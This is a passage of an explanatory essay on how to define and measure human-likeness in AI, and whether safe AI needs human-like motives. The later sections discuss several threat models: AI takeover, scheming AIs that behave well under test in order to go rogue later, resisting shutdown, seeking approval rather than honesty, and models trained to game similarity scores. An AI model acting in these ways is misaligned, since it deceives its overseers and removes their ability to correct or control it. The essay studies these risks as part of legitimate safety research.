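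The choice of measures also affects the average. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* notes that many popular similarity measures are closely related, and some are essentially identical. An average that includes both RSA and CKA, for example, counts nearly the same thing twice.

If one system is closer to people than another on every axis, it ranks higher whatever the weights are, so we can compare the two without an overall score. We can't compare A and B this way, because neither is closer on every axis.

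### The candidate definitions

We could pick one demanding criterion and call any system that meets it human-like, instead of averaging all the measures. The main candidates differ in what they require and in how easily a machine could meet them without resembling people in other ways.

| Definition | What it demands | What would satisfy it cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable output | Judges can't tell the machine from a person | A short chat, an unskilled judge and a prompt to use slang |
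| Matched response distributions | The machine gives each answer as often as people do | A table of published percentages and a random number generator |
| Shared errors and invariances | It fails on the same inputs as people and ignores the same differences | A record of people's mistakes on a known set of inputs |
| Matched representations | Inputs produce similar patterns inside it and inside a brain | A very flexible mapping, or inputs that hide the differences |
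| Matched steps | It goes through the same intermediate steps as people | A vague description of the steps, or written working that doesn't affect the answer |
| Composite index | A weighted total is high enough | Excellent scores on a few heavily weighted parts |

Researchers can close many of these loopholes. A stored table fails on new questions, and a random number generator fails when researchers check that a simulated person's answers fit together. Invariances are especially hard to fake because researchers can build the test from the machine itself. A network's metamers, for example, don't exist until someone has analysed that network, so nobody can store the answers in advance.

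Matched representations are easier to achieve by accident. Dujmović and colleagues, in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, show that two systems can get a high RSA score even though they classify objects in qualitatively different ways. Suppose one system classifies objects by shape and the other by texture. If the animals with similar shapes in the test pictures also have similar fur, both systems will treat the same animals as alike. Only pictures that separate shape from texture will reveal the difference, so Dujmović and colleagues recommend changing the images deliberately.

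A definition that requires a machine to follow the same steps as people can be too strict. If it required the schoolbook method of addition, for example, it would exclude many people doing sums in their heads. Any definition of human-likeness should at least count ordinary people as human-like, which is the reason for comparing how far a machine is from people with how far people are from one another.

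Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, offers a recent composite. Its subject is narrower than human-likeness in general: whether an AI assistant that has adapted to one user has taken over part of that user's thinking. For each mental function, such as planning or writing in a certain style, both the AI and the person get a score between 0 and 1. The overall index is

(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ)

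where the a's are the AI's scores, the h's are the person's and the w's are weights. Zhao would set the weights by how often the person uses each function and how much depends on it, then check whether other plausible weights change the result. That is a sensible answer to Goodman, because it ties the weights to a stated purpose.

But a weighted total lets strengths make up for weaknesses. If the person scores 1 on everything and the weights are equal, an index of 0.5 could mean the AI scores 0.5 on every function, or 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Zhao therefore adds a requirement of "functional equivalence", under which the AI must come within a set tolerance of the person on each function in a chosen group. It must also cope with new situations, and its internal representations must preserve relations such as which things the person finds similar. These last two conditions are meant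 to exclude a lookup table like Block's.

However, the requirement sets only a minimum. In Zhao's example, people predict their own scheduling decisions for the next day with 75% accuracy, so an AI needs 69% to pass. An AI with 95% accuracy would also pass, although it would predict people's decisions much better than they do. It would also raise the index above 1, which Zhao describes as the maximum. For a function like this, the index measures whether the AI is good enough to replace the person rather than how closely it resembles them.

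### Requiring everything at once

We could avoid weights by requiring a machine to fall within the human range on every measure. The NeuroAI Turing Test does part of this by requiring a match in both behaviour and internal activity.

Many real people would fail at least one test in a long list like this. Suppose there are 20 unrelated measures, each with a human range that excludes the most unusual 5% of people. Only about 36% of people (0.95^20) would pass all 20. To let 95% of people pass, each measure could exclude only about one person in 400, and researchers would need data from thousands of people on every measure to find where the human range ends. If the measures were related, the problem would be smaller but would remain.

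A machine might score within the human range on every test but have a combination of scores that hardly any person has, such as the memory span of a small child and the vocabulary of a professor. A complete definition would therefore also have to compare combinations of scores, which requires even more data, from people who have all taken the same tests.

The closest thing to a rigorous general definition is probably that a machine is human-like if its whole set of scores would not be unusual for a person from a named reference group. But this still depends on which measures are chosen, and nobody has the data to apply it. We would also learn little about current systems from it, since they would all fail. Image models already fall short of the human baseline on distorted photographs alone.

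### A profile for a stated purpose

A more practical option is to report the scores separately and say which ones matter for a particular use. Momennejad proposes a similar approach, a rubric with three dimensions: human-like behaviour, neural plausibility (how closely a system resembles the brain) and engineering. The rubric grades the aims and contributions of research projects, not the systems themselves, and the grades are deliberately qualitative. A project can contribute a lot on one dimension and nothing on another without being a failure. Momennejad also says that more dimensions can be added.

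A company that wants artificial participants for a survey needs to know whether their answers are as varied as its customers' answers, and whether each simulated person is consistent. It has no reason to care whether the system's internal activity resembles activity in V1, the primary visual cortex. Someone designing a driver-assistance system may want to know whether it misses the same pedestrians as the driver, because a system that shares the driver's mistakes is a poor backup. A low score for shared errors is desirable in this case, but it would lower an overall human-likeness score.

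Neuroscientists need finer distinctions within a single axis. Feather and colleagues recommend combining measures of the overall arrangement of inputs, which inputs are close neighbours, how much information about the brain a model contains, and whether single units in the model correspond to single neurons. If a model does well on the first measure but badly on the last, researchers know what to work on next.

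A profile gives researchers more chances to pick a flattering result. A team with ten scores can report only the best two and describe its system as human-like "in key respects". To prevent this, researchers should state the purpose, the reference group and the minimum score for each measure before running the tests, and publish all the results.

### When a human concept doesn't fit a machine

Each measure in a profile still needs a name, and the names usually come from psychology. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. "Theory of mind", for instance, is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. When a child passes a false-belief test, we expect the child to understand other minds in everyday life too. That expectation comes from experience with children, and it may not hold for language models.

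The psychologist Tomer Ullman gave an early example in 2023. In a standard theory-of-mind test, a bag contains popcorn but is labeled "chocolate", and the model has to say what a person who finds the bag thinks is in it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, the model still answered that the person would believe the label. At least for GPT-3.5, the original test had not measured what its name suggested.

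In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave language models and 1,907 people a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. Llama 2 appeared to beat people only on the faux pas test. Further experiments suggested that Llama 2 tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story, while GPT-4 tended to avoid giving a definite answer. Averaging these tests into one score for theory of mind would have hidden these differences. Newer models do much better on such tests, but higher scores alone don't show that the tests measure one ability.

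Theory of mind isn't perfectly unified in people either. In 2019, Katherine Rice Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay gave children and adults several theory-of-mind tests and found little relation between their scores on different tests, so we can't fault machines for a similar lack of coherence.

A fair check would compare how test scores correlate in people with how they correlate in models. But models are less independent than people, because many share training data or descend from the same base model. Fifty models from five families may provide little more information than five models would. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to report results for specific tasks, such as "predicts where someone will look for a hidden object", than for the broad abilities those tasks are supposed to represent.

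### Superhuman skill

A machine that multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly is easy to tell from a person. So if human-like means indistinguishable from people on every task, a machine with any superhuman skill can't be human-like, however closely it resembles us in everything else.

Turing saw the problem and suggested that the machine could hide its skill. In a sample exchange in his 1950 paper, someone asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine playing the imitation game would make mistakes on purpose.

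A definition therefore has to say whether it covers what a machine does or what it can do. In 2020, for example, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a chess program called Maia to predict the moves of ordinary players at a given skill level, rather than to win. It predicted about half of their moves, more than the strongest programs did. A system containing both Maia and a top chess program could play like a club player or far better than the world champion, depending on its instructions. When it played like a club player, its behaviour would be human-like even though its capacities were not.

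A system used for simulation should be judged by its behaviour. To learn what a system might do when someone rewards it for winning, we have to measure its capacities. Researchers can still test whether the problems that are harder for people are also harder for a superhuman system, as studies of reasoning length have done. But on problems that only the machine can solve, there are no human answers to compare with its own.

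### When a measure becomes a training goal

Developers can train models to meet any published definition, and this training can raise a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. This happened with HAL, where models learned to make typing errors because the errors raised their human-likeness score.

Measures of internal similarity have the same weakness. Cloos and colleagues took recordings of brain activity from five experiments on monkeys and directly adjusted artificial data to increase its measured similarity to the recordings. With some measures, including linear regression and CKA, the artificial data could score high without encoding information that the animals needed for their task. When researchers across a field keep whichever models score best, they also optimize for the score, though more slowly and not necessarily on purpose.

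*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* argues that this has already happened in neuroscience. According to the paper, researchers never agreed on what makes a good model of the brain, so they used the ability to predict neural activity as a substitute and then overfitted to it. In one case, the models that best predicted activity did not match key properties of the circuit they were supposed to explain.

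Keeping some test items secret only partly helps. Gokce and Schrimpf found an almost perfect correlation between their results on public and private Brain-Score data, so their models had not just fitted the public items. But secret pictures scored by the same method have the same weaknesses as the public ones, and a model that exploits those weaknesses will do well on both sets.

It is better to test models on something their training didn't target. After Muttenthaler and colleagues trained models on odd-one-out choices, a high score on more such choices was weak evidence of wider similarity to people. The match with people's response times was stronger evidence because the models weren't trained on response times, although they had learned from estimates of human uncertainty. Comparing models' and people's mistakes on distorted photographs, or how they learn a new category, would be a more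 independent test still. Because the measures correlate only weakly, training that raises one score is unlikely to raise the others automatically, so the measures can serve as checks on each other as long as developers leave some of them out of training.

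## Does AI need to be human-like to be safe?

A profile of human-likeness might be useful for safety, but researchers disagree about what it should contain. They disagree mostly about motives. Some think an AI with inhuman motives would destroy humanity once it became powerful enough. Others think it could be safe if it reliably followed instructions, and still others worry more about AI that resembles us too closely.

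### The alien-drives argument

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that inhuman motives would be fatal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic at the time, reviews their case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He reconstructs it in four steps:

1. Current training methods produce AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
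2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it wants most.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, the result will be a world that is almost worthless to people.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first step with an analogy to evolution. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that evolution favoured ancestors who spread their genes but gave them other desires, such as for hot meals. Those desires helped people spread their genes until they became clever enough to invent birth control.

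*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* describes a hypothetical offer to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children for $1. A parent normally passes on 23 chromosomes to a child, so the offer would spread your genes as much as having about 43,000 children. Anyone who cared only about spreading their genes would pay at once, but someone who wants to raise a child might see no point in it.

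*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* applies the analogy to AI. Training examples that reward helpful answers fit two targets equally well: doing what helps people, and doing what makes people say it helped. As with the red square that could be a dax or a wug, the examples don't determine which target the AI will adopt. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's models are learning to win approval.

The second step depends on how hard the AI pursues its goals. In an example Yudkowsky has used for years, an AI shares every human value except the dislike of boredom. It might be a little repetitive as an assistant, but if it controlled the universe, it might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described the danger as "very, very smart things rearranging the world for their own weird purposes", with human deaths as a side effect.

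In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human concepts may well influence the drives of an AI trained on human writing, but that caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target. They also don't expect human instincts to appear in AIs just because those instincts are useful. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they argue that human curiosity reflects a sense of which things are worth investigating. An AI could presumably work out what is worth investigating without enjoying discovery.

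### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith isn't sure that AI will have alien drives. Evolution couldn't make our ancestors want genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. But language models learn concepts such as honesty early on, so later training can build motives out of them. He also complains that pessimists treat a chatbot's strange behaviour as evidence that safety is hard, but don't treat the rarity of such behaviour as evidence that safety is easy. Still, he finds it plausible that models' motives are quite alien, and asks what would follow if they were.

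Carlsmith's main reply is that the argument applies to AI that tries to bring about its favourite long-term future. Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if we could trust it to do this without ever correcting it. Carlsmith agrees that current methods can't produce a safe sovereign, but he doesn't think developers should try to build one. He wants AI that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Researchers often call an AI that accepts correction "corrigible".

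An AI like this would judge an action by what kind of action it is, not only by its results. Someone with a firm rule against lying might refuse to lie today even if they knew that refusing would lead them to tell five lies later. Carlsmith thinks such a rule can work even if the AI's version is slightly alien. Suppose one AI is safe partly because it cares about honesty. Another cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agreed with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI is also safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Two honest people can also disagree about odd hypothetical cases.

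Carlsmith compares following a rule to recognising cats. Adversarial patterns that wouldn't fool a person can fool image networks, but the networks still recognise ordinary cats well enough to be useful. Searching for the most cat-like image possible would require a more accurate concept of a cat, because the search would exploit any flaw in the concept. Network metamers, which often look like noise to people, show how a search can expose such flaws.

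But Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. If we knew that an AI understood honesty exactly as people do, we could be more confident about what it would do in untested cases. Alien motives could also lead an AI to scheme, behaving well in tests so that it can go rogue later. An AI that could destroy the world must also be far more reliable than one that labels photographs.

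### How easy would a takeover be?

Each side's argument depends on how much power the AI has. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with many drives to have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it would always gain something from more resources. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to take over, but perhaps not a sufficient one. It might object to the methods required, or fear the consequences of failing. Those considerations matter unless takeover is easy and there are many ways to do it.

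If takeover is that easy, Carlsmith's defence is weak, because an AI with a rule against lying could find a method that doesn't involve lies. Carlsmith points out that human-like motives wouldn't solve the problem either. By the same reasoning, an AI with ideal human values and perfect human scruples would look for an honourable way to take over. Its human-likeness would affect what it did afterwards, but not whether people lost control of the world.

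If takeover is hard, safety depends on how reliably the AI rejects the dangerous options it does have. An AI that rejects 99.99% of them will still accept about ten out of 100,000. Carlsmith hopes that if a few copies of an AI go rogue, people can use the others to help contain them. But if a single failure could be fatal, a 99.99% rejection rate is far too low.

The two sides also disagree about how unfamiliar those options will be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it would have so many more options. Carlsmith suggests that developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it again before giving it any. That would reduce the problem only if developers were patient enough and the AI didn't fake good behaviour in the tests.

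Carlsmith is most optimistic about AI of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help researchers make later systems safe. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien drives. He differs from Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence built with today's methods mainly in how certain he is of disaster.

### Copying human drives and human learning

Other researchers want to avoid alien motives altogether. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes assumes that someone will eventually build AI that learns the way the human brain does. He asks what should go in its reward function, the part of the program that determines what it finds rewarding. He starts from two human social drives: "sympathy reward", which makes us feel good when others do, and "approval reward", which makes us feel good when others think well of us. Byrnes thinks approval reward also leads us to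 take pride in traits such as honesty.

An AI with only the sympathy drive might strap everyone to a table and drug them into bliss. Byrnes hopes pride and respect for other people's preferences would prevent this. But an AI that wants approval may find it easier to seem honest than to be honest. He compares two people who become proud wine experts, one because their friends admire wine experts and the other because they love wine. He would like AI to become honest the way the second person becomes an expert, starting from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding.

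In copying human traits, Byrnes would leave out bloodlust and status-seeking. He worries that the AI might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Some human decency may also depend on the chance of getting caught, which would be negligible for a superintelligent AI. Byrnes expects even his favourite version of the plan to fail, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

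Neuroscientists have proposed copying other features of the brain. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) review seven approaches, including training AI on brain recordings, working out what the brain optimizes when it learns, and simulating a brain in biological detail. They hope such methods could make AI systems easier to check and better at handling unexpected inputs and interpreting what people want. They doubt that working at only one of Marr's levels would be enough, because detailed biological simulations are probably many years away and a model of only the brain's goals or algorithms might miss whatever makes the brain robust. They call many of the proposals embryonic.

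The Human Inductive Bias Project studies how people learn. Pang's *Investigating intersection between mathematical models of human and machine learning* describes an attempt to connect deep learning with the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory that brains work to reduce their surprise at what they sense. The hope is that a theory covering both human and machine learning would help developers give AI human traits such as trust, honesty and corrigibility. The British research agency ARIA funded this branch of the project until spring 2026, and Pang has submitted the final results.

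AISafety.info's *What are Inductive Biases* gives an example of how a better understanding of networks' inductive biases could help us judge a safety argument. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that an AI is unlikely to learn to behave well only until it is strong enough to rebel, because networks don't readily learn such abrupt changes in behaviour.

Shallow Review's *Human inductive biases* estimates that the field has the equivalent of four full-time researchers. It lists Muttenthaler and colleagues' retraining of vision models among the results, but that work didn't test anything like honesty. Corrigibility is also an odd trait to copy from people. Carlsmith points out that people generally resist death and brainwashing, which are the closest human equivalents of shutdown and retraining.

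### An experiment on learning human values

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether having representations similar to people's helps a machine learn what people approve of. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. For each of ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were to one another.

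A simple learning program then had to find actions that people rated highly. On each of 1,000 turns, it chose one of ten actions from a set of 25 and received a score close to the average human rating. It predicted the scores of other actions from those of similar ones, using a language model's fixed judgements of similarity. If the language model treats stealing a quarter as similar to not paying a taxi driver, a low score for one rightly lowers the program's prediction for the other. If it treats stealing a quarter as similar to buying coffee, because both involve shops and coins, the program wrongly predicts a low score for buying coffee. Afterwards, the program had to choose among the other 25 actions without further learning.

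Wynn and colleagues repeated this with similarity judgements from 20 language models. The models' judgements correlated with people's at between 0.06 and 0.40. The table shows how that similarity related to the program's performance on morality. A "bad" action is one that people rated below 50.

| Correlation of similarity to people with | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Average morality score | 0.36 | 0.63 |
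| Number of bad actions | 0.14 | −0.69 |

Systems with more human-like representations tended to make better choices, especially on new actions. Their average scores on new actions also tended to be higher for eight of the other nine qualities. The exception was an action's difficulty, which may depend too much on the individual.

The evidence is mixed on whether programs with more human-like representations learned more safely. For morality and three other qualities, they took slightly more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these programs chose more actions that people rated just below the cut-off of 50, but far fewer that people rated close to 0. Whether that is safer depends on how much worse a serious wrong is than a minor one.

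Two further tests suggest that similarity to people caused some of the improvement. When the researchers gradually shifted a language model's similarity judgements towards people's, the program's performance improved. They also compared a program that used the human similarity judgements with one that treated actions as similar if their descriptions were equally long. When learning morality, the program using human judgements took about 38 bad actions in 1,000 turns, while the one using length took about 594. The program using length did better when the task was to learn to pick long descriptions. So human-like representations help with learning human values, but not with every task.

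The effects were much weaker when nine chatbots played the game themselves. Similarity had a correlation of only 0.10 with average score and −0.16 with bad actions. Most chatbots averaged less than one bad action, so there was little room for improvement.

The p-values in the main experiment probably overstate how well the results would extend to other models. Some correlations as weak as 0.13 have p-values below 0.0001, which is impossible with 20 data points, so the calculation must have treated repeated runs of the same models as independent evidence. The ratings also came only from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

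The experiment's biggest limitation for safety is that the researchers built the program to seek high human ratings. The experiment shows that human-like representations make it easier to learn what people approve of, but it can't show that they make an AI care about that approval. An AI that wanted to deceive people would also benefit from knowing what they approve of.

### Why resemblance could be dangerous

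People are not an especially safe model for AI. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own groups and often fail to cooperate. They don't think copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi would solve this, partly because a copy could turn out differently in a new environment, as identical twins do. They recommend copying only selected features, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate. This works only if researchers can separate the good features from the bad. Trying to understand what someone else wants, for example, is useful both for helping them and for manipulating them.

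Language models may already have acquired some human vices from their training text. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), the researcher Eric Drexler notes that models learn from writers who want to survive and gain power, and can reproduce such behaviour when the context prompts it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that a model that lies only appears to deceive, because it has no interests of its own. He accepts that this can still be worrying, and a model that convincingly imitates a fraudster could take someone's money.

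A human-like manner creates risks even if the system has no harmful goals. People find it hard to predict where language models will fail. If a chatbot sounds like a competent colleague, users may expect it to know what such a colleague would know, and trust it in cases where it fails. Scammers can also use language models to pose as customers, officials or friends. A safe system might therefore need human-like judgement but an obviously artificial manner.

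Developers keep the AI systems that please people, and Drexler fears that AI could become so good at giving people what they seem to want that it weakens their judgement and independence. He cites social media algorithms, which companies selected to hold people's attention. The algorithms did so, and caused harm in the process.

Drexler also questions whether powerful AI needs to be like a person or an animal. Animals evolved under pressure to survive and reproduce, while developers adjust an AI to perform tasks, and its survival isn't part of the objective. In a comment on the field's mistakes, he adds that even the "rational agent" of AI theory is modelled on people, because it began as an idealised description of human decision-makers. On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares make superintelligence too human by expecting it to be a single agent that pursues its own goals.

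Drexler would divide large projects among many AI systems. Some would propose plans, others would criticise them, and others would carry out limited tasks, while people made the main decisions. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), which discusses an earlier version of his ideas, gives the example of Google Translate and AlphaGo, separate programs that nobody had a reason to combine. The example is weaker now that a single language model can translate, write code and play games. Drexler's newer proposal allows for general models, as long as nobody turns them into one agent with lasting goals.

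Drexler says he only has to show that some safe designs exist, while his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI will become dangerous. The existence of safe designs is enough to refute the claim that dangerous AI is inevitable, but companies may still build other designs. Carlsmith expects strong demand for AI that can pursue an instruction such as "make me money" for years, which is much closer to the kind of agent Drexler wants to avoid.

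### Which tests measure what matters for safety

The arguments rely on different axes, and the evidence for each leaves out something important.

| Claim | Axis | Closest existing evidence | What the evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien drives will diverge from human values | Generalisation | Training on insecure code led to hostility elsewhere | How people would extend the same training |
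| AI can follow instructions safely despite alien motives | Generalisation and robustness | Chatbots mostly follow instructions on new requests | Situations where going rogue could succeed |
| Human-like drives or learning would make AI safer | Internal workings and generalisation | Retraining on human judgements improved vision models | Honesty and corrigibility |
| Human-like representations help AI learn values | Internal workings | The experiment with 50 actions | Whether the AI cares about what it learns |
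| A human-like manner invites misplaced trust | Behaviour | Turing tests and studies of how well people predict models | How much harm the trust causes |

Carlsmith's claim is unusual because it makes safety depend on how reliably a system handles dangerous inputs rather than how closely it resembles people. Ordinary measures of behavioural similarity may even give safer models lower scores. Post-training, which teaches models to follow instructions, also makes them slightly worse at predicting people's choices in psychology experiments.

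No existing test measures whether an AI behaves as people do when it could deceive others or gain power without getting caught. Researchers could already measure a related ability by giving people and models the same instructions and a list of unfamiliar plans, asking which plans break the instructions, and comparing the mistakes. This would show whether a model applies concepts such as "honest" and "permitted" to new cases as people do, but not whether it would choose an honest plan over a dishonest one.

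It is hard to test whether an AI would take over if it could. A scheming AI would behave well whenever it suspected a test, and nobody can safely give it a real chance. We also lack a good human-human baseline, because few people have ever held unchecked power and those who did were far from a random sample.
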